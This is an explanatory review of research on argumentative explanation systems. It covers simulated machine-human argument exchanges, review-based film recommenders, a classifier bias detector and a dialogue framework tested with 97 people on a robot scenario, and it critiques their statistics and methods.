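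The offset then reduces the resolution rate from 13.9% to 5.3%, roughly in proportion to the average score of a learnt argument. If the human's base scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the offset can't push them below 0, that average is 0.5 with no offset, 0.405 with an offset of 0.1, and 0.18 with an offset of 0.4. An exactly proportional fall would have given rates of 11.3%, 8.9%, 6.8% and 5.0% for the four offsets, and the simulations gave 11.2%, 8.6%, 6.7% and 5.3%. In these runs, any other equal cut in the average weight of the machine's arguments might therefore have had about the same effect.

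With the offset fixed at 0.2, an unrestricted greedy machine resolved 18.8% of conflicts and the shallow machine 8.6%. The greedy machine may have done better because it gave more arguments, so Rago and colleagues also limited it to four arguments and then to three. With four it resolved 11.9% of conflicts, still significantly more than the shallow machine, but with three it resolved 9.8%, which was not a significant difference.

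This comparison changes the human's behaviour as well as the machine's, because the human who faces the greedy machine also replies. In some of the extra agreements, it was the machine that gave way. Multiplying the resolution rate by the persuasion rate gives the share of all exchanges in which the machine persuaded the human. This share is 8.6% for the shallow machine. For the greedy machine, it is 8.2% with a limit of three arguments, 9.4% with a limit of four and 14.9% with no limit. A greedy machine limited to four arguments is therefore hardly more persuasive than a shallow one, and the difference is too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 runs.

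The greedy machine does use fewer arguments of its own. With a limit of four contributions, its resolved exchanges contain 3.88 on average, and if the two sides alternate, only about two of these come from the machine. The shallow machine used 3.27 arguments. The greedy machine becomes clearly more persuasive when it can keep replying for as long as it has something to add.

### Who gives way

The largest increases in the results come from letting the machine learn. With a constant of 0.5, a greedy machine resolves 42.2% of conflicts, and with a constant of 1 it resolves 55.5%, the highest rate of any setting. The same multiplication shows where these agreements come from:

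| Machine | c | Human adopts machine's stance | Machine adopts human's stance | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, up to 4 | – | 8.6% | 0% | 91.4% |
| Greedy | 0 | 14.9% | 3.9% | 81.2% |
| Greedy | 0.5 | 13.3% | 28.9% | 57.8% |
| Greedy | 1 | 11.3% | 44.2% | 44.5% |
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 20.1% | 28.3% | 51.6% |

(The shares are percentages of all exchanges with an offset of 0.2. They ignore agreements on a neutral stance, which requires a score of exactly 0.5 and should be rare.)

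As the greedy machine becomes more credulous, the share of humans it persuades falls slightly, from 14.9% to 11.3%, so all of the extra agreement comes from the machine yielding. The persuasion rate exaggerates this decline, dropping from 79.3% to 20.4%, mostly because the machine changes its own mind more often, which increases the total used to calculate the rate.

That smaller fall probably happens because an exchange stops at the first agreement. A credulous machine often agrees early, so its contribution rate drops from 7.16 to 5.24, and some humans never hear the fourth or fifth argument that would have persuaded them.

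The counterfactual machine resolves 6.2 points more conflicts than a greedy machine with the same constant of 0.5. The two machines yield about equally often (28.3% and 28.9%), but the share of humans persuaded rises from 13.3% with the greedy machine to 20.1% with the counterfactual one, so the whole gain comes from better persuasion. This is the paper's best evidence that the strongest argument isn't always the most effective one. The resolution rate understates the effect, because the counterfactual machine persuades humans about 1.5 times as often as the greedy one.

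Even so, the counterfactual machine concedes more often than the human, although both choose arguments by the same rule. Much of the difference probably comes from their scores for learnt arguments. The machine gives each one 0.5, while the human's average is about 0.32 after the offset, again assuming a uniform distribution.

### Accurate arguments that don't persuade

Shallow machines have the highest contribution accuracy, around 58%, but resolve the fewest conflicts. The unrestricted greedy machine resolves more than twice as many, with an accuracy of only 35.7%.

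Accuracy compares a contribution with the machine's other options, and the best option may still be too weak to resolve the conflict. Suppose the human scores e at 0.9 and the machine has three direct attackers of e. The first lowers the score to 0.8, the second to 0.7 and the third to 0.6, and each was the best contribution available at the time. The machine's accuracy is perfect, but the human's stance is still positive and the machine has no arguments left to contribute.

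Direct arguments are also more likely to be the best ones. Under DF-QuAD, a change in an argument's strength never causes a larger change in the argument it attacks or supports, so the effect tends to shrink on its way to e, as the effect of the friend's opinion did in the film example. Shallow machines choose only from direct arguments, while greedy machines often choose arguments further from e, where a strong argument can have little effect.

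At the greedy machine's first turn, the exchange graph contains only e, so the machine has to contribute its strongest direct argument, exactly as a shallow machine with a limit of one does. The shallow machine was accurate 45.4% of the time, while the greedy machine's overall accuracy was 35.7%, so the greedy machine's later contributions must have been less accurate than its first. Their effects still accumulate, so a later argument can resolve a conflict that a more accurate first argument only reduced, even if the later one is inaccurate.

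The shallow machine's accuracy rises from 45.4% to 58.3% as the limit on how many arguments it can contribute at once increases, although the formal definition suggests it should fall. By that definition, a contribution is accurate if it would have moved the human most when added alone, so usually only one of three arguments contributed together can qualify. This may have happened because the program scored the arguments one after another. Once the useful ones are gone, the rest tie at no effect, and each then counts as the best available. If so, part of the shallow machine's high accuracy comes from how the arguments were scored.

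### A machine that can't learn but changes its mind

The unrestricted greedy machine adopted the human's stance in about a fifth of its resolved exchanges, or 3.9% of all runs, even though a constant of 0 should make it unable to learn. This can happen when the human contributes a new argument and later supports it with one that the machine already accepts, as with the friend's opinion and the good acting in the previous section.

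If the program picks the four rules equally often, a quarter of the machines should be using QuAD, whose sudden jumps make these changes of mind easier. Suppose a machine gives e a base score of 0.3 and has one supporter of strength 0.4. Its score for e is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, a positive stance. The human now contributes an attacker, which the machine scores at 0, and then supports it with an argument the machine already scores at 0.05, which raises the attacker's score to 0.05. On the attackers' side, QuAD computes 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.285. It then averages 0.285 and 0.58 to get about 0.43, so the machine's stance turns negative. Under DF-QuAD, e would only fall to 0.545 and the stance would stay positive.

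As expected, changes of mind that need two contributions from the human were more common in longer exchanges. The machine came to agree with the human in 1.6% of all runs when it could contribute up to three arguments, 2.5% with up to four, and 3.9% without a limit.

### How firm the numbers are

The researchers compared resolution rates with chi-squared tests and treated a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two settings really had the same rate. Several reported values are smaller than an ordinary chi-squared test gives when it treats the two sets of 1,000 runs as independent:

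| Resolution rates compared | Reported p-value | Ordinary unpaired test |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% and 13.0% (shallow, up to 2 and up to 3) | below 0.005 | 0.016 |
| 13.9% and 11.2% (offsets of 0 and 0.1) | below 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 11.2% and 8.6% (offsets of 0.1 and 0.2) | below 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 8.6% and 6.7% (offsets of 0.2 and 0.3) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 6.7% and 5.3% (offsets of 0.3 and 0.4) | 0.03 | 0.19 |
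| 8.6% and 9.8% (shallow, and greedy up to 3) | 0.202 | 0.35 |
| 8.6% and 11.9% (shallow, and greedy up to 4) | below 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 42.2% and 48.4% (greedy and counterfactual) | below 0.01 | 0.005 |

A paired test may explain the gap. The researchers used the same private graphs for every strategy, so each run in one setting has a counterpart in the others. A paired test uses only the graphs where the outcome changed. If an offset of 0.1 prevented 27 agreements and created none, the rate would fall from 13.9% to 11.2%. Those 27 changes in the same direction would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

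But the runs don't seem to match completely. A shallow machine with a limit of five gives the human everything that one with a limit of four does, and sometimes one more argument against the human's stance. The extra argument can't move the human back towards that stance, so if the base scores were identical, the higher limit would resolve at least as many conflicts. It resolved 137, while the lower limit resolved 139. The program therefore probably drew new base scores for the human's learnt arguments in each setting, which would make a paired test less sensitive.

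A less favourable explanation is that the tests treated one of the two rates as known instead of as an estimate from 1,000 runs. For 8.6% against 9.8%, a chi-squared test that treats 9.8% as known gives exactly the reported 0.202. This method is also consistent with the other reported p-values for resolution rates, except the 0.09 and 0.03 in the offset runs. It would make differences look more certain than they are, because it ignores the random error in one of the rates. The code could show whether this explanation is right. The paper refers readers to GitHub, where CLArg-group lists a public repository called "argumentative_exchanges".

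The choice of test affects individual steps more than the overall pattern. The total decline from 13.9% to 5.3% and the increases from learning are far too large to be chance under any of these tests. The counterfactual machine's gain of 6.2 points has an unpaired 95% interval of 1.8 to 10.6 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size. The machine's advantage in humans persuaded is estimated slightly more precisely, at 6.8 points with an interval of about 3.5 to 10.

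These intervals only describe what would happen if someone ran the same program again. With enough runs, almost any difference between two settings becomes statistically significant, so the size of an effect matters more than its p-value. That size depends on how the program builds its graphs.

### What random graphs leave out

The paper reports results for one kind of graph, with 30 arguments, up to six branches at each point and equal numbers of attacks and supports. At least one result, the gap between the greedy and shallow behaviours, must depend on that shape, so it could be smaller or larger in a real application. If every argument bore directly on e, Proposition 5 would apply, and a greedy machine's only advantage over a shallow one with a limit of one would be more turns. In a graph with long chains and few direct arguments, a shallow machine would have almost no arguments to contribute.

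Random base scores also make each agent's opinions unrelated to one another. A person who distrusts film reviewers will probably give low scores to all their complaints, so a machine could learn from her first reaction to try something else. In the simulations, the human's response to one argument doesn't help predict the response to the next. This removes a reason for the machine to adapt to the listener, although such adaptation is supposed to be a large part of the benefit of dialogue.

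The settings also leave some comparisons open. No shallow machine faces a human who replies, so the effects of greedy behaviour and of the replies can't be separated. The counterfactual machine appears only with a constant of 0.5, so the table doesn't show whether it keeps its advantage when it ignores the human or believes everything. Its accuracy may also rise above 50.5% when both sides evaluate arguments alike, since it predicts the human's reaction with its own semantics, which differs from the human's in most runs.

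Other work supports the broad result that behaviour affects agreement. DebateLab@KIT's *Arguments Drive Polarisation Dynamics in a Formal Model* describes it as already known that arguing can bring artificial agents to agree, and that the size of the effect depends on how they argue. But that literature is also about artificial agents, and the simulations of Rago and colleagues involved no people. Their simulated human listens to every argument and never gets bored or misunderstands. A resolved exchange with an unrestricted greedy or counterfactual machine takes between five and seven contributions on average, and a real user might leave sooner.

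Finally, the simulations don't assign e a truth value, so an exchange in which a correct machine gives in to a mistaken human counts as resolved, just like the reverse. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) simulates a related problem in group deliberation, where people with limited information can reach a consensus although they would disagree fundamentally if they knew everything. The same could happen in an AX, since each agent starts with half of the arguments and the exchange stops as soon as the stances match. To check, the program could give both agents all 30 arguments in the universal graph after each agreement, draw base scores for the ones they lacked, and count how often they still agreed.

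## Where the machine's arguments come from: film reviews, recommendations and bias detection

In the simulations, a program generated the machine's private graph at random. To explain a real prediction, the machine needs a graph that reflects how the model reached it. Work on extracting such graphs predates the AX. Between 2018 and 2020, Rago, Toni and Oana Cocarascu built film recommenders and a review summariser on argument graphs, and the AX developed from the conversations those systems allowed.

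The strengths of arguments are usually calculated from the attacks and supports between them. Rago describes a general method that works in reverse. The designer treats quantities the model already computes, such as the activation of a neuron, as the strengths, then labels each link between parts of the model that behaves like an attack or a support. A link may count as an attack, for instance, if a rise in one value lowers the other. Researchers have used versions of this method on causal models, recommenders and several types of neural network, including image classifiers. As of 2024, Rago knew of no argument graph built this way for the transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

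### Turning reviews into votes

The website Rotten Tomatoes scores a film by the percentage of critics who liked it, and labels it "Fresh" at 60% or more. A lukewarm review counts as much as a rave, and the score doesn't tell a reader who cares mainly about acting what the critics thought of it. Cocarascu, Rago and Toni (2019), in *Extracting dialogical explanations for review aggregations with argumentative dialogical agents*, replace the percentage with the strength of an argument. Their system works as follows:

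1. It lists the film's features, such as acting, directing, writing and themes, and their sub-features, such as a particular actor. Some come from the film's credits and others from the reviews.
2. It splits each review into phrases at words like "but" and "despite".
3. It uses sentiment analysis to label each phrase positive or negative, and drops those that are close to neutral.
4. It records each remaining phrase as the critic's vote on whatever the phrase mentions. "Performance" counts towards acting, unless the phrase names an actor.
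5. It builds a QBAF in which sub-features bear on features and features bear on the film. The critics' sentiment determines the base scores and the relations.

One critic of *Wonder Wheel* praised Kate Winslet's performance but wrote that the film soon lost its charm. That sentence becomes a positive vote for Winslet and a negative one for the film. It also praised the cinematography, which isn't among the four features above, so this praise is not counted. Another critic called the film entertaining, like the fairground ride it is named after. Because "fairground" matches the theme of amusement parks, the theme gets a positive vote too, although the critic was only making a comparison.

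Suppose the film has a base score of 0.5, the acting 0.3, the writing 0.4 and Winslet 0.6. Winslet supports the acting, the acting supports the film, and the writing attacks the film. Under DF-QuAD, Winslet raises the acting to 0.72, and the film scores 0.66. Without Winslet, the film would score 0.45. A user who asks why the film did well can learn that critics liked the acting. If she asks why they liked it, the answer is Winslet, one step further down the graph.

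The user can ask questions in this way, but she can't add her own opinion of Winslet to the graph. The relations also depend on the overall sentiment. If critics disliked the acting, the acting would attack the film, and praise for Winslet would attack the acting instead of supporting it. A few new reviews could therefore turn a support into an attack, which an AX forbids once an agent has contributed the relation.

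Cocarascu and colleagues report that the film's strength is comparable with its Rotten Tomatoes score. This checks the total but not the reasons, since a system could match the score using the wrong features. Oksanen (2020), in *ADA-X*, extended the approach to reviews of any product. The automated *ADA-X* (2025) was tested on Amazon and Disneyland reviews. A language model judged the quality of its features, and the original ratings were the standard for its totals.

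### Ratings as strengths

A recommender can treat "you would like this film" as an argument and the film's predicted rating as the argument's strength. The 2018 recommender by Rago, Cocarascu and Toni did this with three relations: attack, support and a "neutralising" relation that dilutes the others. *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues, 2020) dropped the neutralising relation and simplified the calculation so that a user's corrections would have predictable effects.

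In the paper's example, a user has rated three films on a scale from −1 to 1: *My Fair Lady* at 1, *The Birds* at 0.4 and *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* at −0.8. The recommender has to predict her rating for *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, which stars Audrey Hepburn and counts as a drama and a romance.

- Hepburn gets a predicted rating of 1, from *My Fair Lady*.
- Drama gets 0.2, the average of all three films.
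- Romance gets −0.8, from *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg*.

The recommender averages the two genres' scores to get −0.3. It then takes a weighted average of the actor and genre scores, with weights of 0.5 and 0.8 for this user, to get (0.5 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.3) / 1.3 = 0.2. In the graph, Hepburn and drama support the recommendation and romance attacks it. If the user hadn't rated a film, the recommender could use similar users' ratings instead.

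This design loses little accuracy on most of the data. On Netflix ratings, 86% of its predictions were within one star of the true rating, compared with 88% for the best standard method and 77% for the 2018 recommender. On one of two MovieLens datasets, though, it was the least accurate of the seven methods tested, at 77% compared with 82% for the best.

### Correcting the recommender

Suppose the user disagrees with the recommendation. The recommender can show her a table of up to three supporting features, a short text, or a conversation that reveals the same reasons as the text one at a time. Here the text would say that it recommended the film because of its actors, and that it inferred she likes Hepburn because she liked *My Fair Lady*. She can reply at any link in this chain. The paper fixes the direction of each change but not its size, so the new values below are only illustrations:

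| Her reply | What the recommender changes | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| I don't care about a film's actors | weight of actors, from 0.5 to 0.2 | −0.04 |
| I dislike Audrey Hepburn | rating of Hepburn, from 1 to −0.5 | −0.38 |
| But I dislike *My Fair Lady* | rating of that film, from 1 to −0.5 | −0.53 |

Any of these replies reverses the recommendation, but they affect other films differently. Disliking Hepburn lowers the prediction for every unrated film she appears in, while disliking *My Fair Lady* also lowers the rating for drama. If the recommender has relied on similar users, the user can also say that she doesn't care what other people think. However, the weights must stay above 0, so actors and other users always have some influence on the prediction, even when she asks for them to be ignored.

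The 2020 paper proves that changing one rating moves the predictions that depend on it in the same direction. The proof has a gap when the user rejects a film that only other people had rated. Suppose she has rated one romance at −0.8, similar users' ratings for two other romances come to 1 and 0.9, and her ratings and theirs have equal weight. The predicted rating for romance is (−0.8 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.075. The recommender cites the film rated 1, she replies that she dislikes it, and the recommender records her rating as −0.5. That film now counts among her own ratings, so her average rises to −0.65 and the other users' average falls to 0.9. The predicted rating for romance therefore rises to 0.125, although she has just objected to a romance.

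Even without this gap, the proof would show only the direction of each change, not that the recommendations get closer to what she likes. The researchers left testing that for future work because it would need a large user study.

### What users understood and preferred

They did run a smaller study with 75 participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Participants rated films and then said whether they agreed with the recommender's predictions. As in an AX, the explanations started from a disagreement. The 51 participants who disagreed with a prediction and gave usable answers each saw two types of explanation for it.

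Before and after the first explanation, participants chose from nine descriptions of how the recommender worked. Significantly more chose the correct one afterwards, whichever type of explanation they had seen. Their trust in the recommendations also rose, but they didn't feel they understood the recommender any better. Every group received an explanation, so some of the improvement could come from answering the same questions twice. The explanations also came close to stating the correct description, so choosing it required little more than reading them.

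Participants slightly preferred the table to the text, and preferred the text to the conversation, even though 18 of the 19 conversations included at least two replies from the user. Several participants said they wanted all the information at once. The researchers note that paid participants have a reason to finish quickly, which favours the shorter formats. Rago also summarises a 2021 follow-up, *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations*, in which all three formats again improved comprehension and trust, and users again differed in which they preferred.

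A dissertation from another group, *Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews*, is more favourable to conversation, reporting that interactive explanations can improve users' ratings of explanation quality and system transparency. These findings are compatible, because people can benefit from a conversation and still prefer a table. None of these results shows that people argue well with a recommender, or that it recommends better films afterwards.

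### Arguing about whether a classifier is biased

The explanandum doesn't have to be a prediction. Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection*, build a graph about the claim that a classifier is biased against a group, such as African-American defendants. They start with one person and find the most similar people in the data, who form a neighbourhood. The graph for that neighbourhood has four arguments:

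- P: members of the group get good outcomes here. (The base score is the share who do.)
- Q: other people get good outcomes here. (The base score is the share who do.)
- D: the group is at a disadvantage here. (Q supports it, P attacks it, base score 0.)
- A: the group is at an advantage here. (P supports it, Q attacks it, base score 0.)

If 50% of the group and 70% of the others get good outcomes, DF-QuAD gives A a strength of 0 and D a strength of 0.2, which is the gap between the two shares.

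Someone could choose a neighbourhood that gives the answer they want, so three further arguments can attack both D and A: that the neighbourhood is too small, that it leaves out people who fall between those it includes, or that nearly everyone in it belongs to one group. Suppose the designer wants at least 100 people and the neighbourhood has 90. The argument about size gets a base score of 0.1, the attackers of D combine to 0.55, and D falls to 0.15. With 50 people, the argument about size gets a base score of 0.5 and D falls to 0.

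The D and A arguments from several neighbourhoods then support and attack the main claim, that the classifier is biased. In the experiments, these neighbourhoods were the nearest 50, 100 and 200 people, so the nearest 50 appear in all three. DF-QuAD nevertheless treats the three neighbourhoods as separate pieces of evidence. If the gap is 0.2 each time and nothing else attacks D, it gives the main claim a strength of 0.488. Even that would count as a negative stance under the 0.5 cut-off used in the AX examples, so a designer who wanted to use the graph in an exchange would have to set a lower neutral value.

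Ayoobi and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 people at a time, using classifiers that they had deliberately biased. It identified every case correctly when it combined the three neighbourhoods. An earlier argumentative method also identified every case correctly for a classifier that rejected all women, but it found none of the bias in one that rejected all Black women, because it looks at one feature at a time. The earlier method was 70% accurate on a third classifier, which rejected women whose neighbourhoods already showed a gap between men and women. This last test favoured the new method because the new method measures that same gap.

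In tests on real data, the new method reported bias against 77 African-American defendants for a classifier trained on COMPAS, while the earlier method reported 2. For ChatGPT-4o, which had no special training on these data, the counts were 129 and 0. Ayoobi and colleagues note that the first result is in line with earlier research on COMPAS. But nobody knows the right answer for real data, so a higher count could reflect more false alarms as well as more bias found. A difference in predictions between similar people also doesn't prove that the classifier uses race, because they may still differ in other ways that affect the prediction.

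Ayoobi and colleagues sketch how a debate could use the graph. One side claims that African-American defendants are at a disadvantage among the 100 most similar people, and the other replies that some of those defendants do get parole. Each side could also defend its own neighbourhood and criticise the other's. For the wording, they point to the conversational templates in Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues (2025), *Argumentative review aggregation and dialogical explanations*. A live debate would also need software that matches a person's reply to the right part of the graph, which they leave to future work, along with any study with users.

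### When the graph and the model come apart

These graphs are faithful to different things:

| System | What its graph describes | What the graph can get wrong or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Review summariser | how the system calculates the film's score | what the critics meant |
| Recommender | how the system calculates a predicted rating | what the user likes |
| Bias detector | the classifier's outputs for similar people | how the classifier produced those outputs |

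Rago calls the review explanations faithful to the aggregation, which they are almost by design, because the graph produces the score. The recommender's graph is equally close to its calculation, although an explanation may show only part of the graph. The text about Hepburn, for instance, leaves out the romance that counted against the film. The bias graph uses only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works with any classifier but contains none of the classifier's reasoning.

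An unfaithful graph can mislead the person even if she wins the exchange. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but the machine's graph gives her short employment history as the reason. She replies that she has a permanent contract, the machine's stance on the loan becomes positive, and the exchange is resolved. The model still rejects her application, because its decision never depended on her employment.

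The same problem can arise with a graph that was faithful at the start, because when the machine in an AX learns an argument, its private graph changes but the framework doesn't change the model. The recommender avoids this because its graph and its predictions come from the same ratings, so a correction changes both. For most other models, a designer would have to decide whether a lost argument should change the prediction, send it to a human reviewer, or just be recorded.

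A user can sometimes expose an unfaithful explanation by asking about another case. *On Monotonicity of Dispute Trees as Explanations for Case-Based Reasoning*, by Paulino-Passos and Toni, gives the example of a model that accepts a loan application from a 50-year-old who earns £50,000. The explanation is that the model would have refused a 75-year-old who earns £43,000, and that no smaller change in the same direction would have led to a refusal. A 65-year-old who earns £45,000 should therefore get the loan, and if the model refuses, the explanation was wrong. Paulino-Passos and Toni also warn that an explainer could use a record of earlier questions to avoid being caught. An AX has only one explanandum, so the user has no second case to check.

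Their remedy applies to a model that decides new cases by comparing them with past ones. The remedy explains each decision with a tree of past cases that attack one another. They prove that when the same tree also fits a new case, it gives the model's actual decision for that case, so the explanation can't contradict what the model does later. This guarantee holds only if the model is already an argument graph, which a typical neural network is not.

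### The person's side

None of these systems supplies the human's graph. In a live exchange, the human doesn't have to write out her graph, because she can judge the machine's arguments in her head. The system only needs to turn each of her replies into an attack or a support. The recommender does this with a fixed menu, which works as long as her objection is on it. The menu has no option for the user in the earlier example, who planned to watch a long film over two evenings.

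A language model could instead translate the user's free text into arguments. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues point out in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) that language models handle unstructured text well, while computational argumentation has depended on information prepared for each domain. But translation can change the user's meaning. If the user writes "my friend loved it, but she loves everything", the language model should record both a reason to see the film and an attack on that reason. If it records only the reason, it turns the user's doubt into an endorsement. The system could show the user the relations and ask for confirmation before adding them to the exchange graph, because the user can't withdraw them afterwards.

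## A dialogue that answers objections: a study with 97 people

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) proposes DR-Arg, a framework in which a user questions or counters each of the machine's replies until she understands why it made its decision. Unlike an AX, DR-Arg does not aim at agreement, so she may still think the decision is wrong. Vasileiou and colleagues tested DR-Arg on people, whereas Rago and colleagues tested the AX only in simulations.

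### Model reconciliation

DR-Arg extends model reconciliation, a method from automated planning. A planning program has a model of its task, which includes the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. It uses this model to find the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. A person with a different model may think the plan is wasteful or pointless. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model. The explanation is complete if the plan is the best one in the corrected model.

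Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to carry a block across a room. It may topple if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised, so it picks up the block, tucks in its arm (which also lowers its torso), drives, and puts the block down. A user who thinks it can drive in any position sees no reason for it to tuck its arm. The shortest complete explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. This leaves out the torso, so she would still expect the robot to drive safely with its arm tucked and its torso up. The robot could avoid this by listing every difference between its model and hers, but the list might be very long.

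People seem to make the same trade-off. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked participants to explain a route to a teammate whose map was out of date. The 12 participants with no limit on length mostly corrected the whole map. The 10 who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the shortest complete explanation. In a second study, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best one, and those who asked for an explanation were usually right.

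The researchers had drawn the outdated maps themselves, so they knew what the listener believed, but a robot would have to guess. If it wrongly assumed that the user knew about the arm, it would find nothing to explain, and a single-shot explanation gives her no chance to point out the mistake. The 2017 paper acknowledges that the robot would have to learn the user's model, but assumes that the model is available and that she can plan as well as the robot. Even a perfect model of her beliefs might not determine which explanation to give her. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can be equally short, and that users value them differently.

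### Four moves

In DR-Arg, the machine and the user each have a knowledge base, a set of facts and if-then rules written in logic. The machine's knowledge base contains its information about the task. The user's contains the information she thinks the machine has, and it can be empty. She understands a decision if it follows from her knowledge base, so she can understand it without believing it.

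An argument is a set of statements that together imply a claim, with no contradictions and no unnecessary statements. A counterargument is an argument whose statements contradict those of another. The two sides take turns and have four moves:

- Query: the user asks for a reason for the decision, or for something the machine has said in support of it.
- Support: the machine gives an argument for whatever the user has just queried.
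- Refute: either side gives a counterargument to something the other has said.
- Understand: either side acknowledges the other's position, without having to agree with it.

Nobody may repeat an argument. The user refutes if she can, and otherwise queries. When she can do neither, she uses the "understand" move and the dialogue ends.

The paper's example uses only letters, but it could be about a trip to the cinema. The machine predicts that the user would enjoy a film, and she asks why. It replies that the film is by her favourite director and has good reviews, and that she enjoys films with both. She counters that it runs for three hours, which is too long for her. The machine counters that it runs for 90 minutes and, when she queries this, adds that the cinema is showing the short cut. She objects that this cinema always shows that director's films in the long cut. The machine has no reply,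 and both sides use the "understand" move. (By a literal reading of the definitions, the machine could still insist that the cinema is showing the short cut. The paper's example leaves out such moves.)

Her last objection combines her own knowledge of the cinema with a fact she learnt from the machine, that the film is by her favourite director. She could not build this argument during an AX, where private graphs grow only through other agents' contributions. DR-Arg allows it because its arguments have an internal structure, so each side can combine its own statements with the other's. The structure also determines which arguments conflict, so the two sides don't have to agree on this in advance, unlike in an AX.

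However, DR-Arg has no base scores, so a user who half trusts film reviewers can't give their complaints half the weight. The roles are also fixed. The machine explains and the user asks, so the machine can't question the user's objections.

### What the guarantees cover

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every dialogue ends, because both knowledge bases are finite, nobody can repeat an argument, and a side with nothing else to contribute can always use the "understand" move. They also prove that every completed dialogue succeeds, meaning that the decision follows from the user's knowledge base once she has updated it. To update it, she adds as many of the machine's arguments as she needs and removes only as many of her own statements as she must to avoid contradictions.

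In the cinema example, she therefore gives up her objection about the long cut, although the machine never answered it. That is reasonable only because her knowledge base describes the machine's assumptions, which include that the cinema is showing the short cut. But if she is right about the cinema, the prediction depends on a false premise and the dialogue doesn't correct it. In an AX, her objection could have changed the machine's stance, unless the machine gave it a base score of 0.

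The second guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the machine's first reply already implies the decision. Adding that reply to her knowledge base would be enough for success. A complete single-shot explanation would meet the same standard, so the guarantee doesn't show that the rest of the dialogue is useful.

People may also change more of their beliefs than they need to. In one of three experiments in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025), 60 participants received information that contradicted what they had been told about everyday situations, along with an explanation. In two types of problem, one change would have removed the contradiction, but participants made an average of 2.14 changes in one type and 2.87 in the other. A user who learns that the film is short might similarly discard more beliefs than the update rule predicts.

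### Measuring understanding in simulations

To measure how much a dialogue adds, Vasileiou and colleagues compare the two knowledge bases. Write K for the statements in a knowledge base and F for the basic facts that follow from it (that something is true or false), with U for the user and M for the machine. With equal weights, the similarity is

½ · 2|K_U ∩ K_M| / (|K_U| + |K_M|) + ½ · 2|F_U ∩ F_M| / (|F_U| + |F_M|)

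In the cinema example, the similarity starts at 0 and rises to ½ · 14/16 + ½ · 12/13, or about 0.90, after the full dialogue. A single-shot explanation would only mention the director, the reviews and the user's tastes, and correct her belief about the three hours. The paper reports a similarity of 0.50 for this explanation, but the formula gives ½ · 6/13 + ½ · 8/12, or about 0.56.

The single-shot explanation also creates a new misunderstanding. Once the user knows who directed the film, her rule about the cinema implies that the long cut is showing, so she wrongly infers that the machine's conclusion is the same. In the dialogue, she raises this point and learns the machine's actual conclusion.

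The researchers then ran dialogues between programs with randomly generated knowledge bases. They tested 16 knowledge base sizes, from 200 to 800,000 statements, at four levels of conflict, and averaged five runs for each combination. The dialogue increased similarity more than a single-shot method in 62 of the 64 combinations. With the largest knowledge bases and the most conflict, the increase was 67.6% for the dialogue and 37.8% for the single-shot method.

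That dialogue took 556 moves and more than 14 minutes of computing, which is longer than any user would sit through. The measure also favours longer explanations. A single-shot method tries to change as little as possible, so it leaves most of the differences in place. A machine that output its entire knowledge base would score very well. The simulations therefore show that a dialogue transfers more information, but not that a person would understand the decision better.

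### The study with Roomie

The human study used a fictional cleaning robot called Roomie. Participants read that they had bought it a month earlier with the full package and were now setting it up. The app showed a red "disconnected" icon but a "connected" status line. The internet cable was plugged in, and a flashing light next to the port suggested that the port was in use.

The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 97 finished. All were proficient in English and had at least an undergraduate education. They received $2.50 and could earn another $2.00 for correct answers about the robot. Everyone began by asking Roomie why it was disconnected. One group then received a single-shot explanation, computed on the assumption that they knew what was in the introduction. The other group could choose from four questions that challenged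 Roomie's replies and stop whenever they liked.

Participants then answered four multiple-choice questions about the causes of the problem. The correct answers were a hardware lock, an expired licence, a low battery (the reason for the flashing light) and an outdated app. Participants also rated three statements about the explanations from 1 to 5, which gave a satisfaction score.

| Group | Participants | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
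|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all participants | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The dialogue group did better on both measures, and both differences were significant at the 0.05 level in t-tests. The gap in comprehension is very large, but the single-shot group's low score is suspicious. Each question had four options, so guessing would give an average of 1. The group averaged 0.30, which means that something led these participants to the wrong answers.

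The introduction may have led participants to wrong answers. Two of the wrong options, that the port was in use and that Roomie was connected to the internet, repeat what it suggested, and participants who learnt nothing different would naturally choose them. In the paper's account of the scenario, the single-shot explanation mentions the outdated app and the expired licence, which answer two of the four questions. Participants who had read this should have scored far higher, so either the explanation used in the study left out these causes or almost everyone missed them.

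The two groups therefore seem to have differed in how much information they received, as well as in whether they had a dialogue or a single explanation. A third group that read everything from the dialogue on one page could have helped separate these effects. In the study by Kruschel and colleagues, that format worked as well as a chatbot.

Vasileiou and colleagues conclude from the subgroups that asking one question helps and asking several helps more. But the 11 participants who asked one question scored close to chance. Participants also chose how many questions to ask, so the more careful ones may have both asked more and scored higher.

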